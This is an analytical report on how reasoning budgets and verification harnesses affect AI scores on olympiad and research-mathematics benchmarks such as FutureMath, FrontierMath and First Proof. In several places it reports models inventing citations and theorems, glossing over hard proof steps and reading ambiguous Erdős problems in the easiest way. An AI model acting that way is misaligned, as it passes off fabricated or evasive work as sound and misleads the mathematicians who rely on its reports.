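The harder problems came from FutureMath Basic, an internal Google set of PhD-level exercises. Feng and colleagues don't give its size and publish only one problem from it. That problem concerns N particles, each in one of q ≥ 3 states. Every configuration has weight e^(βU), where U is the number of ordered pairs of particles in the same state (counting each particle with itself), divided by 2N, and Z is the sum of all the weights. When β is small, configurations that spread the particles evenly over the states dominate the sum, and (log Z)/N tends to β/(2q) + log q as N grows. This formula fails when β is large, because configurations that concentrate the particles in one state then dominate. The task is to find the largest β at which the formula still holds.

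Aletheia's solution turns the sum into a maximisation over the shares p₁, …, p_q of particles in each state. As N grows, (log Z)/N tends to the largest value of

(β/2)·Σpₖ² − Σpₖ log pₖ

The first term is larger when the shares are concentrated, and the second is larger when they are even. At a maximum, the shares can take at most two different values, which leaves two candidates, the even split and an arrangement with one large share x and the rest equal. Aletheia cites a published analysis of the same model for part of this step. The two candidates tie when x = (q − 1)/q, which gives β = 2(q − 1)/(q − 2) · log(q − 1), or about 2.77 for q = 3. A solver who checks only small departures from the even split would answer β = q, which is 3 in this case, because that is where the even split becomes unstable. The uneven arrangement overtakes it at the smaller β.

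Physicists know this as the Potts model, and someone familiar with it will know to compare distant arrangements. The argument is not much longer than an olympiad solution, but it relies on graduate-level theorems about large random systems. If the example is typical, FutureMath Basic tests specialist knowledge more than discovery. Feng and colleagues' scale of mathematical significance puts both olympiad problems and PhD exercises in the lowest class. The experiment therefore compares school mathematics with specialist mathematics and is weaker evidence about open-ended research.

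### The two curves

Luong and Mirrokni (2026) describe both curves in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, a Google post. Scores below that come from the curves are approximate.

| | IMO-ProofBench Advanced | FutureMath Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Think, July 2025, best score | 65.7% | no curve |
| Deep Think, January 2026, best score | about 90% | about 38% |
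| Shape of the January curve | steady rise | starts at 0%, early peak of 30%, fluctuates, highest at the end |
| Aletheia | 92% to 95% | about 46% |

Only the January model has a curve on both sets, so the paired comparison rests on one model.

Feng and colleagues label reasoning budgets as powers of two, in a unit they don't define. The January model solved Problem 3 of the 2024 IMO with a minor mistake at 2⁷ units, and Problem 5 of the same contest at 2⁸. At 2¹², it solved Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, which the July model had failed to solve. The model may have seen the 2024 problems in training, and the 2025 problems had been public for six months, so these are not clean tests.

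The January model matched the July model's olympiad scores with about a hundredth of the computing. A factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings, so half a year of development helped as much as doubling the budget six or seven times. The January model's scores also went about 24 points above the level where the July model's had levelled off, so the improvement wasn't only in efficiency.

Feng and colleagues report that olympiad scores kept rising as computing increased by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. They say this when describing their preparation for the 2025 IMO, so it probably refers mainly to the July model. If so, the plateau was a limit of that model rather than of olympiad problems.

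### Lower, but not clearly earlier

Feng and colleagues report a plateau only for the olympiad problems. For the PhD-level exercises in FutureMath, they report a similar relationship between computing and score, at significantly lower accuracy. There is therefore little evidence that scores levelled off sooner on the more advanced mathematics.

The model may have reached its limit at the early peak of 30%, with only random variation afterwards, or its score may still have been rising slowly and the early peak may have been a lucky run. The highest of the eight scores came last, which slightly favours a continued rise, because random variation around a fixed level would put the highest score last one time in eight. But the gap of eight percentage points between the early peak and the final score would be only four problems if the set had 50, and luck could produce a difference that large between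 two runs at the same budget.

The gain per doubling is also hard to compare. The olympiad chart runs from 30% to 90% and the FutureMath scores from 0% to 38%, so the two ranges barely overlap. If the January curve flattens near 90%, that may only be because few points are left to gain.

So the experiment shows lower scores on PhD-level exercises but doesn't establish whether those scores had stopped rising. It also gives no good evidence that they stopped rising at a smaller budget.

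Feng and colleagues concluded that larger budgets alone would not be enough for research mathematics, and this holds even if scores keep rising with the budget. If the FutureMath curve spans twelve doublings of the budget, its 38-point rise is about three points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 90% would take another 16 doublings, or about 65,000 times the largest budget tried. The mathematicians who assessed the model also found that its mistakes and fabrications made it less effective at the longer arguments research requires.

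### Aletheia's cycle and its scores

They responded with Aletheia, which generates, checks and revises solutions in a cycle. If the verifier finds minor faults, the reviser revises the solution and the verifier checks it again, but if the verifier finds a critical flaw, the generator starts again from the problem.

Feng and colleagues offer two guesses about why a separate check helps. Training may reward a model for giving confident answers even when it can't solve the problem. Or a long record of the model's own reasoning may seem to support a wrong conclusion, making the model more likely to accept it. If the second guess is right, it would also explain why one long attempt can be a poor use of a large budget.

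Sources give several scores for Aletheia on the olympiad set:

| Source | Base model | Overall score | Score on the 29 problems answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 11 February 2026 | January 2026 | 95.1% | 98.3% |
| Feng and colleagues, 6 March 2026 | January 2026 | 93% | 96% |
| Feng and colleagues, 6 March 2026 | February 2026 | 95% | not given |

InfoQ's *Google's Aletheia Advances the State of the Art of Fully Autonomous Agentic* (2026) gives a fourth figure, about 91.9%. Bazir, writing for Aigazine, attributes this figure to the benchmark's leaderboard.

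A score of 91.9% is 193 points out of 210, 93% is about 195, and 95.1% is just under 200, so the three scores differ by less than one problem's points. The February and March versions of the paper describe the same base model and the same number of answers, so the score most likely dropped from 95.1% to 93% because somebody regraded the proofs more strictly. The leaderboard's figure may come from another round of grading. Depending on which figure is used, Aletheia beat Deep Think's best olympiad score by two to five percentage points, which is at most about one and a half problems.

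Aletheia made more difference on FutureMath Basic. It answered fewer than 60% of the problems, and over 82% of its answers were correct. Its overall score of about 46% suggests that it answered around 56% of the problems, getting about 10% of the set wrong and leaving 44% unanswered. Deep Think at its largest budget got about 38% right and, if it always gave an answer, the other 62% wrong. Aletheia scored only eight points higher, but by these estimates it gave about a sixth as many wrong answers.

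Aletheia also seems to have used less compute, but nobody can set its budget in advance, so it has one score on each problem set rather than a curve showing how scores change with compute. The FutureMath comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of checking either. Feng and colleagues mention that Aletheia used a search tool on the Potts problem, while Deep Think had no tools and made little progress on it. The olympiad comparison isolates that benefit better because neither system had tools.

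### The verifier on harder problems

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that an online database listed as open. Its verifier approved 212 answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them, and found 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant, because Aletheia often interpreted an ambiguous statement in whatever way made it easiest. Some of the 13 solutions were already in the literature.

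An approved answer was thus far less likely to be right than on FutureMath Basic, where over 82% were. One might infer that the verifier works much worse on research problems, but the arithmetic suggests another cause. Aletheia gave no technically correct solution to 637 of the Erdős problems, and the verifier approved a wrong answer to 137 of those, or 22%. On FutureMath Basic, it approved wrong answers to about 10 of every 54 problems that Aletheia didn't solve, or 19%. The verifier let through wrong answers at about the same rate both times. There were just far fewer correct answers to go with them, since most of the Erdős problems were beyond the system. (The Erdős run also used an older and weaker base model, so the comparison is rough.)

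A harness that keeps generating answers until its verifier approves one will eventually get a wrong answer approved on many of the problems it can't solve, and a larger reasoning budget allows more attempts. These errors do little harm on a set where the harness can solve most problems, but on open problems they can outnumber the correct answers.

Feng and colleagues also gave Deep Think the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think solved eight, using the same base model and about twice the computing per problem. This favours Aletheia's way of using a budget, but the comparison may overstate the advantage because it includes only problems Aletheia had already solved, and a second run of Aletheia might have missed some of them too. The same caution applies to a comparison on five sets of questions behind the group's research papers. With similar total computing, Deep Think reproduced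 Aletheia's help on three of them, though it proved a weaker bound on one of those three.

### Why the PhD-level scores were lower

The Potts problem is consistent with Feng and colleagues' view that models know advanced subjects only superficially, which longer thinking can't easily remedy. But extra computing did help on at least one question from current research. Three mathematicians had submitted a calculation in arithmetic geometry to an internal benchmark. No model could solve it at first, but attempts improved visibly as the developers increased the budget, and the July 2025 model eventually found the answer. The mathematicians preferred its solution to their own and used it in their paper. The models also changed during this period, so the improvement can't be attributed to the budget alone.

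Missing knowledge also leads to invented citations. When asked about a particular knot, a model without search cited a theorem from a paper that doesn't exist. Olympiad solutions give a model fewer chances to do this because they need only standard theorems. Internet access alone didn't solve the problem. After Google trained the model extensively to use search, the model made up far fewer titles and authors, but it still attributed results to real papers that don't contain them.

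Since the Deep Think curves come from runs without tools, some of the 62% shortfall on FutureMath Basic may be due to the protocol rather than the model. Aletheia's 46% doesn't show how much, because Aletheia differs from Deep Think in its checking as well as its tools. Python, at least, would probably have changed little, since Feng and colleagues found that it only marginally reduced calculation errors. A fairer test of research ability would let models look things up, as *IMProofBench* (2025) does. It has 77 proof problems from expert mathematicians and gives models web search and mathematical software such as SageMath.

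Errors in the benchmark are another possible cause. Nobody outside Google can check FutureMath Basic for them, and FrontierMath has shown that a set of advanced problems can contain many. Human grading reduces the risk of rejecting a correct solution, because an expert who reads the argument may notice that the official answer is wrong, while a program would reject it. Even so, it would be surprising if a private set of specialist problems had no errors.

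Finally, Google had prepared Deep Think specifically for olympiad problems. The developers used IMO-ProofBench to help identify promising systems, and Luong and colleagues report grading 170 internal systems on its 30 advanced problems. Choosing the best of so many systems on so few problems can favor those that were lucky or happened to suit the problems. This inflates the olympiad score, but probably not by much. The July model scored 61.1% on the 18 newly written problems and 69.0% on those from the USA olympiad. At the 2025 IMO, whose problems nobody could have used for selection, it earned 35 of 42 points, or 83%. Olympiad-heavy training could still widen the gap by improving contest skills more than the skills needed for specialist mathematics.

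Each of these causes would lower scores on PhD-level exercises, and one experiment can't separate them. Running Deep Think with search on FutureMath Basic at the same budgets would have helped most. If scores had risen at every budget, missing knowledge would be the better explanation, and if they had hardly changed, weak reasoning would be.

### The same costly modes on both kinds of problem

Separate tests of the same products allow a rougher comparison. Luong and colleagues graded several ordinary models and their high-compute versions on the olympiad set, and Epoch AI tested them on the original FrontierMath.

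| Cheaper and costlier product | IMO-ProofBench Advanced | FrontierMath (v1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 17.6% to 37.6% | 10% to 29% (Tiers 1 to 3) |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 20.0% to 28.6% | 12.5% to 12.5% (Tier 4) |

Google's larger-budget mode, Deep Think, added 20 points on olympiad proofs and 19 on FrontierMath, from fairly similar starting scores. The Deep Think curves don't allow this kind of comparison, which shows no sign that the harder mathematics benefited less. However, connection errors and web search made Deep Think look better on FrontierMath, while errors in the benchmark's stored answers lowered its score. OpenAI's larger-budget mode added nearly nine points on olympiad proofs and none on FrontierMath's Tier 4. Tier 4 has only 48 problems, so the test could easily have missed a gain of a few points, and the tests of GPT-5 may have used different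 effort settings.

Deep Think's gain also depends on the choice of olympiad test. Luong and colleagues also built IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems with short answers, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.2% and Deep Think 71.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. FrontierMath also uses final answers, so by this comparison Deep Think helped much more on research-style problems than on olympiad ones. The difference is smaller, but in the same direction, when measured by the share of failures removed. Deep Think eliminated 11% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures on IMO-AnswerBench and 21% on FrontierMath. On the olympiad proofs, it recovered 24% of the points that Gemini 2.5 Pro had lost.

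### Olympiad scores by the summer of 2026

Comparisons like these are becoming harder to make because the best models now lose few olympiad points. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points at the IMO. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported the first perfect score by an AI model in July 2026. The model came from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026).

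The cost of a good score has fallen too. For *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran eight models on the six problems of the 2026 IMO and had the proofs graded blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, earned 30 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its run cost 12 cents, about 1/140 as much as Claude Fable 5's. For the strongest models, olympiad scores would now level off at a small reasoning budget, so a research benchmark on which scores were still rising would appear to benefit more from extra computing.

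## The UK AI Security Institute's test with ten times the usual token budget

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models use up to 10 million tokens on each problem, ten times the cap in Epoch AI's standard test. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They recorded much fuller curves than Google's for Deep Think, which use one run per budget, or most FrontierMath comparisons, which give only two or three points for any one model.

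The institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The main experiment ran five benchmarks, including FrontierMath, in the same harness. It used only FrontierMath's 12 public problems.

### How an attempt worked

Each model tried each problem ten times, for a total of 720 attempts. In half of them, the harness confirmed only that it had saved each answer. In the other half, it showed the model whether the answer was right, and a right answer ended the attempt. Otherwise, the model was prompted to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. The model could submit up to 999 times.

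A model can't hold 10 million tokens in context at once, so when the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. The budget covers the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. If every step counts the whole text so far, a model with 100,000 tokens in context uses up 10 million in about 100 steps.

Most attempts ended well before using the full token budget. Once a model had submitted at least three answers, a small judge model, GPT-4o-mini, checked whether they were equivalent, and the harness stopped the attempt if they were. This rule was meant to save money on unproductive loops, but it strongly affects the shape of the curves.

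The harness differed from Epoch AI's in more than its higher token cap. It allowed calculations to run for 180 seconds instead of 30, and it limited the model to 16,000 tokens of reasoning at a stretch.

### The cumulative curve and the plateau rule

The score at a budget of t tokens is the share of attempts in which the model had submitted a right answer by then:

S(t) = (attempts with a right answer within t tokens) / (all attempts)

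This curve can never fall. If a model submits the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one, it keeps the credit.

The scores at 1 million and 10 million tokens come from the same attempts, so a model still working after 1 million tokens counts as having failed at that budget. Epoch AI's test would have made it answer at 660,000 tokens, perhaps correctly. Raising the cap in that test might therefore bring a smaller gain.

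To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

This gives g, the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They say the curve has reached a plateau if g is below 1. Going from 5 million to 10 million tokens doubles the budget, and log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30, so a plateau requires the score to rise by less than about 0.3 points over that range.

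With only 12 problems, that rule makes it very hard for a curve to count as flat. Each model made 60 attempts with feedback and 60 without, so one attempt is worth 1.7 points on either curve. A single attempt that first succeeds after 5 million tokens gives a g of 5.5, so one lucky late success is enough to make a curve count as rising.

By this rule, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving at larger budgets. This difference was somewhat smaller without feedback. A single attempt can change how a model is classified, so the pattern across all six models is better evidence than any one model's classification.

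### What the extra nine million tokens added

Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, which means 84 of the 720 attempts produced their first right answer after the first million tokens. The gain was nearly the same with feedback (11.9 points) and without it (11.4).

McFadyen and colleagues give the average gain as 11.7 ± 11.0 points. The second number appears to be the standard deviation of the six models' gains, so some models must have gained very little and others far more than the average. Gains of 0, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 30 points, for example, would have a mean of 11.7 and a standard deviation of 11.3. The second number can't be the standard error of the average, because for the attempts without feedback it is 12.8, which is larger than the mean of 11.4. The curves never fall, so no gain is negative, and the standard error of six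 such numbers can't exceed their mean.

Treating the six models as a sample gives the average gain a standard error of about 4.5 points. That leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of problems, which is probably larger. Each of the 12 problems is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is 1.4 problems per model. Two problems that usually take more than a million tokens to solve could account for all of it.

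At least 45% of the gain came from longer work before the first answer rather than from repeated guesses. Only 46 of the 720 attempts succeeded after a wrong first submission. Even if all 46 were among the 84 late successes, in the other 38 the model worked for over a million tokens before submitting anything, and its first submission was correct. Those 38 successes account for 5.3 percentage points of the gain.

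The gains on two of the other benchmarks are hard to compare with the gain on this one because they cover very different increases in budget. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from many subjects, which the models here answered without tools. SWE-Bench Pro requires models to change real software.

| Benchmark | Budgets compared (tokens) | Increase | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
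|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In each case the lower budget is the one that testers commonly use, or the top of the usual range. The usual budget for SWE-Bench Pro was already large, and most of the benefit seems to come below it. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, reports a rise of about 25% on software tasks when the budget grows from 1 million to 10 million tokens. So extra computing helps with software as well as mathematics. The difference is that FrontierMath's usual cap was lower relative to what its problems require.

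### New problems, reliability and tokens

A newer model could have a better curve because it solves problems that older models can't, because it solves the same problems more often, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimated these effects separately, calling them reach, reliability and efficiency. They counted a problem as within a model's reach if at least two attempts solved it, so a single lucky success didn't count.

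Reach and reliability both improved on FrontierMath. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance that a problem of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points. The share of successful attempts on problems within reach rose by about 60 points. Both improvements were larger on harder problems.

The newest model used an estimated 32% fewer output tokens per solution than the oldest, but the estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no reduction. Newer models also solved harder problems, which probably take more tokens and so could hide a reduction. Comparing only the problems that every model solved would address this, but there were just four, too few for the analysis.

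These results help explain why the later curves kept rising. If the extra problems a newer model solves are hard ones that take millions of tokens, its score will keep improving at budgets where an older model's score has levelled off.

### Feedback and repeated answers

Telling a model whether its answer was right made little difference on FrontierMath. Further submissions raised the score by 7.5 points with feedback and 5.3 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, they raised it by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where models can check their own work, as in code and mathematics. That may be why feedback added so little on FrontierMath, since a model with Python can already test a formula on small cases.

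Without feedback, 94% of attempts stopped because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, and fewer than 6% used up their 10 million tokens. With feedback, 65% ended with a correct answer, 30% with repeated answers and 5% with an exhausted budget. An attempt that has stopped can't raise the curve any further, so a flat stretch near the cap may just mean that few attempts were still running.

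The 30% is odd because in those attempts the model kept giving the same answer after being told it was wrong. Usually, the model probably had no other answer to give. In some cases, GPT-4o-mini may have judged different answers to be the same, and McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that its reliability could vary between benchmarks. The model may also have been right and the stored answer wrong, in which case repeating its answer was sensible.

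### One long attempt or ten short ones

A model can use 10 million tokens on one long attempt or on ten attempts of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by cutting off their recorded attempts at 1 million tokens and counting a problem as solved if any of the ten had succeeded by then.

| How the tokens are spent on FrontierMath | Average score |
|---|---|
| One attempt, 1 million tokens | about 51% |
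| One attempt, 10 million tokens | 62.5% |
| Ten attempts, 1 million tokens each | 65.3% |

Splitting the budget scored 2.8 points higher. With six models and 12 problems, there were 72 pairs of a model and a problem, so the difference amounts to two pairs. That is too little evidence to call either method better, particularly as a user who split the budget would have to choose among the ten answers.

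Splitting the token budget into ten short attempts began to beat using it all for one long attempt at about 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. With smaller budgets on FrontierMath, each short attempt ended too soon to make progress on many of the problems.

The effect of splitting the budget also varied by model. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones, so each must have solved at least one problem in the long attempt that it failed to solve in all ten attempts of a million tokens each. Since the average gain from splitting was 2.8 points across all six models, the three older models must have gained more than 5.5 points on average. The advantage of splitting tended to shrink with later release dates, but with six models a trend this strong, in either direction, would arise by chance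 about 14% of the time.

Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, offer an explanation of why models might differ in this way. They divide a solution into finding the right idea and carrying it out, and they measure budgets in blocks of 200,000 output tokens. Let α be the chance of finding the idea in any one block, if the model hasn't found it yet. Let ε(m) be the chance of finishing within m blocks, counting the one in which the idea came. The chance of success within K blocks is then

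s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹ ε(K − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to K

Suppose that α is 20% and that the model always needs two blocks to finish. One attempt of eight blocks succeeds 79% of the time, two attempts of four blocks 74%, and four attempts of two blocks 59%, while eight attempts of one block never succeed. If the model could always finish in the block where it found the idea, all four ways of dividing the budget would succeed 83% of the time. Longer attempts therefore help more when the work after the idea takes longer.

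The researchers tested this on 57 olympiad proof problems, with three attempts at each. To measure the second stage alone, they gave models a sketch of the right strategy in at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 finished 162 of 171 proofs within one block and 168 within eight, which left almost no room for continuing to do better than fresh starts. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 113 to 153, and a longer attempt did help that model. In a block-by-block comparison, restarting was slightly better than continuing for GPT-5.5, while continuing was slightly better for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.4, so the advantage of long attempts does not simply grow with each release.

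Whether one long attempt works better than several shorter ones may also depend on the task. FrontierMath problems often need long calculations after the main idea, which would favour long attempts by models good enough to find the idea. On open-ended programming tasks, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that once a model had summarised its context a few times, continuing improved results no faster than independent attempts did. On one packing puzzle with 100 million tokens, three sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones. McFadyen and colleagues also tried splitting the budget into two and five attempts, but they give exact FrontierMath scores only for one and ten.

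### Twelve public problems

McFadyen and colleagues warn that the newer models may have seen the public problems in training, which could exaggerate the improvement in reach and reliability between generations. Memorisation is a poor explanation for the gain beyond 1 million tokens, because a model that has memorised a solution shouldn't need that many tokens to produce it. Heavy memorisation should also have clearly reduced the number of tokens the newer models used.

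Errors in the problems are harder to dismiss. The experiment seems to predate the correction of June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives an overall error rate of 42%, at which about five of the 12 problems would have been faulty. The public problems may have had fewer errors because more people had looked at them, but they were not error-free. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the person who wrote the first public example confirmed that its statement had contained a nonsensical formula until a reader pointed it out. Epoch AI repaired another public problem in January 2026.

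Wrong stored answers would hide late successes rather than create them, so they would make the measured gain too small, not too large.

### Why a plateau belongs to a model and a protocol together

GPT-5 was one of the two models whose scores levelled off early in a single long attempt. But when Epoch AI ran it repeatedly on other FrontierMath problems, new attempts kept solving a few more, so a model that stops improving within one long attempt may still solve more problems if given more attempts.

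Humanity's Last Exam gives a cleaner example because the questions and total budget stay the same. Without feedback, five of the six models levelled off before 5 million tokens in a single attempt. Yet dividing 5 million tokens among ten attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61%. Starting over got many of the models past the point where they had stopped making progress.

Other details of the protocol can also affect when scores plateau and at what level. Stopping attempts after repeated answers makes the plateau start earlier if the model would eventually have changed its answer. Counting only the last submission lowers the plateau if the model replaces correct answers with wrong ones. Better summaries might delay the plateau by preserving useful partial results. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat weak gains as specific to their protocol, and they call their results a conservative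 estimate of what larger budgets can do.

The model matters just as much, though not always in the direction this experiment suggests. McFadyen and colleagues expected fixed budgets to increasingly understate what newer models can do. AISI adds that in software and cybersecurity, the number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person takes to do it, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. If the same were true of mathematics, which AISI did not test, most Tier 4 problems would need far more than 1 million tokens. However, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4 with a cap of 1 million tokens.

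## First Proof, a single query against a costly system

First Proof grades the argument as well as the answer, unlike FrontierMath. Each batch has ten research problems whose human proofs are unpublished. Those proofs could be about five pages long in the first batch (February 2026), eight in the second (June) and twelve in the third (October). AI systems answer in ordinary mathematical prose. Since the second batch, about 30 experts have graded the answers without knowing which system wrote them.

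One of the June problems asks whether a certain heat equation with random noise can have more than one long-run equilibrium. GPT-5.5 Pro correctly answered that it can't and gave what it presented as a complete proof. A program comparing final answers would have marked the response right. But all three referees rejected the proof, according to Abouzaid and colleagues, who run First Proof. The crucial step relied on a published result that guarantees a property almost everywhere, but the model treated the property as holding everywhere. A non-expert would have had trouble spotting this error.

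Referees often saw systems prove the routine steps in great detail but give little detail on the hardest one, calling it standard or citing a paper that doesn't contain it. On another June problem, GPT-5.5 Pro made up a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, and deduced the result from it.

### The first batch

In February the organisers posted the ten problems online and gave everyone a week to solve them. They didn't formally grade the answers or check how much people had helped the AI systems. Together, the systems solved at least six problems, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, but some of the proofs were nearly impossible to check. InfoQ credited Google's Aletheia with six.

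OpenAI used an unreleased model and passed work back and forth between it and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. It admitted that this process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. People also picked the best attempt on some problems, and a computing bill would not include their work, so the February results are little help in estimating what extra computing is worth.

### Scores and costs in the later batches

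From the second batch on, the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and harnesses could call only publicly available models. The June rules set no limit on tokens.

In June, a solution passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions that nobody would have to check. In October, referees gave numerical scores, and a solution needed an average correctness score of at least 0.5 to pass, according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026). First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Its press release doesn't give costs for two of the October systems.

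| Batch | System | Main model | Cost | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Single query | GPT-5.5 Pro | $117 | 5 |
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | $3,186 | 6 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | $4,799 | 5 |
| June | Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1,014 | 1 |
| October | Single query | GPT-6 Astra | $36 | 7 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro | $1,888 | 9 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 4 |
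| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 3 |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | about $2,000 | 0 |

In October, ProofCouncil cost about 52 times as much as asking GPT-6 Astra each question once. It solved two more problems, so each extra solution cost ($1,888 − $36)/2 = $926. The score rose 20 points over nearly six doublings of the budget, or about 3.5 points per doubling. This matches the average gain on FrontierMath in the AISI test, but the match means very little with only ten problems.

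Abouzaid and colleagues passed six of ProofCouncil's June solutions, but according to the press release, both systems solved two more problems in October than in June, which would make ProofCouncil's June total seven. The seventh is presumably the problem on which OpenAI server errors left ProofCouncil without any output. GPT-5.5 Pro solved that problem, and the organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have too. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, also gives ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven". On the nine problems that both systems answered, ProofCouncil solved six and the single query four, at about $1,540 for each extra solution.

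### How much ten problems can establish

On a set of ten problems, a system with an 80% chance of solving each one would solve nine or more 38% of the time and seven or fewer 32% of the time, so two equally good systems could easily score nine and seven.

Comparing the two systems problem by problem adds only a little evidence about which is better. ProofCouncil missed one problem in October. If Astra missed it too, ProofCouncil solved everything Astra did and two more. If the systems were equally good, there would be a 25% chance that ProofCouncil solved both of the problems that only one system solved. If Astra solved the problem that ProofCouncil missed, ProofCouncil solved three of the four problems that only one system solved. The chance of it doing at least that well, again assuming equal ability, would be 31%.

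*From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the June and October results into one success rate, because the problems and the marking changed. The survey's authors include several developers of the UCLA harness, but the warning is sound. Counting only which system won each disputed problem avoids this difficulty, since both systems faced the same referees in each batch. If the server failure is left out, ProofCouncil won both disputed problems in June, and either four out of four or five out of six over the two batches. If the two systems were equally good, ProofCouncil would do at least this well 6% or 11% of the time. Those figures rise to 19% and 23% if the server failure counts as a loss. The harness probably helps, but the evidence is thin.

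It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the harness. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five models behind ProofCouncil in October, including Astra Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. First Proof didn't test Astra Pro alone, so that model could account for some of the gain. It also didn't spend $1,888 on repeated queries to Astra, which would have paid for about 52 attempts at each problem. Those attempts might have included a correct proof for each of the ten problems, but someone would have had to identify the correct proofs among 520 attempts.

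The step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro may have added more than ProofCouncil did on top of it, at much lower cost. Before the second batch, contributors tried their problems on several models, including GPT-5.5 at high and xhigh effort, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of the models solved any of the ten problems in the final set. This is partly due to selection, because the organisers would have dropped a problem that the models solved too easily, but they discarded only two at this stage. GPT-5.5 Pro then solved five of the ten for about $12 per problem, so even the "single query" in June used a high-compute mode.

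### What ProofCouncil does with the money

Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) describe the June version, with its prompts and an analysis of its logs, in *ProofCouncil*. It works in rounds.

1. An author, GPT-5.5 Pro at xhigh effort, writes a proof. It can run code and search the web, and it keeps a file of research notes so that later rounds can build on partial results and avoid dead ends.
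2. The author may send a question to a "council" of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and another GPT-5.5 Pro), which answer without seeing one another's replies. It may also ask a separate coding agent for calculations in specialist mathematical software.
3. A critic, also GPT-5.5 Pro, looks for gaps and errors. It normally remembers earlier drafts, so it can tell whether the author has fixed a fault, but the harness wipes its memory every three rounds.
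4. If the critic accepts the proof, a fresh critic with no memory of the earlier rounds checks it again. The harness returns the proof as a solution only if this critic accepts it too and the author has marked it as ready.
5. Otherwise the author revises the proof, until the rounds, money or time run out.

The fresh critic was worth using on a problem about von Neumann algebras. The critic with a memory accepted the proof in seven rounds, and a fresh critic rejected it every time. The referees also found that the proof needed major revisions. A critic that has followed an argument for several rounds seems to become too likely to accept it. Aletheia's designers suspected a similar problem when a model reads its own reasoning.

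A fresh critic can still miss the same errors as the author. On a problem about matroids (abstract structures that generalise linear independence), a critic accepted a proof whose central claim didn't appear in the papers it cited. When Schmitt and colleagues later gave the same proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, it partly identified the weak point but called for only minor revisions. It described the gap as serious only after they showed it the human solution. More rounds with the same critic would probably not have caught this error.

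The critic could also be too strict. It rejected every draft of ProofCouncil's answer to a question about weighted sums of coin flips, although the referees passed the final version with minor revisions. The harness kept running more rounds on that problem, which brought its cost to $712.

The June costs for each problem show where the rest of the money went. Here are the nine problems that ProofCouncil answered, grouped by who solved them:

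| Solved by | Problems | ProofCouncil's spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ProofCouncil and the single query | 4 | $215 | 7% |
| ProofCouncil only | 2 | $1,025 | 32% |
| Neither | 3 | $1,945 | 61% |

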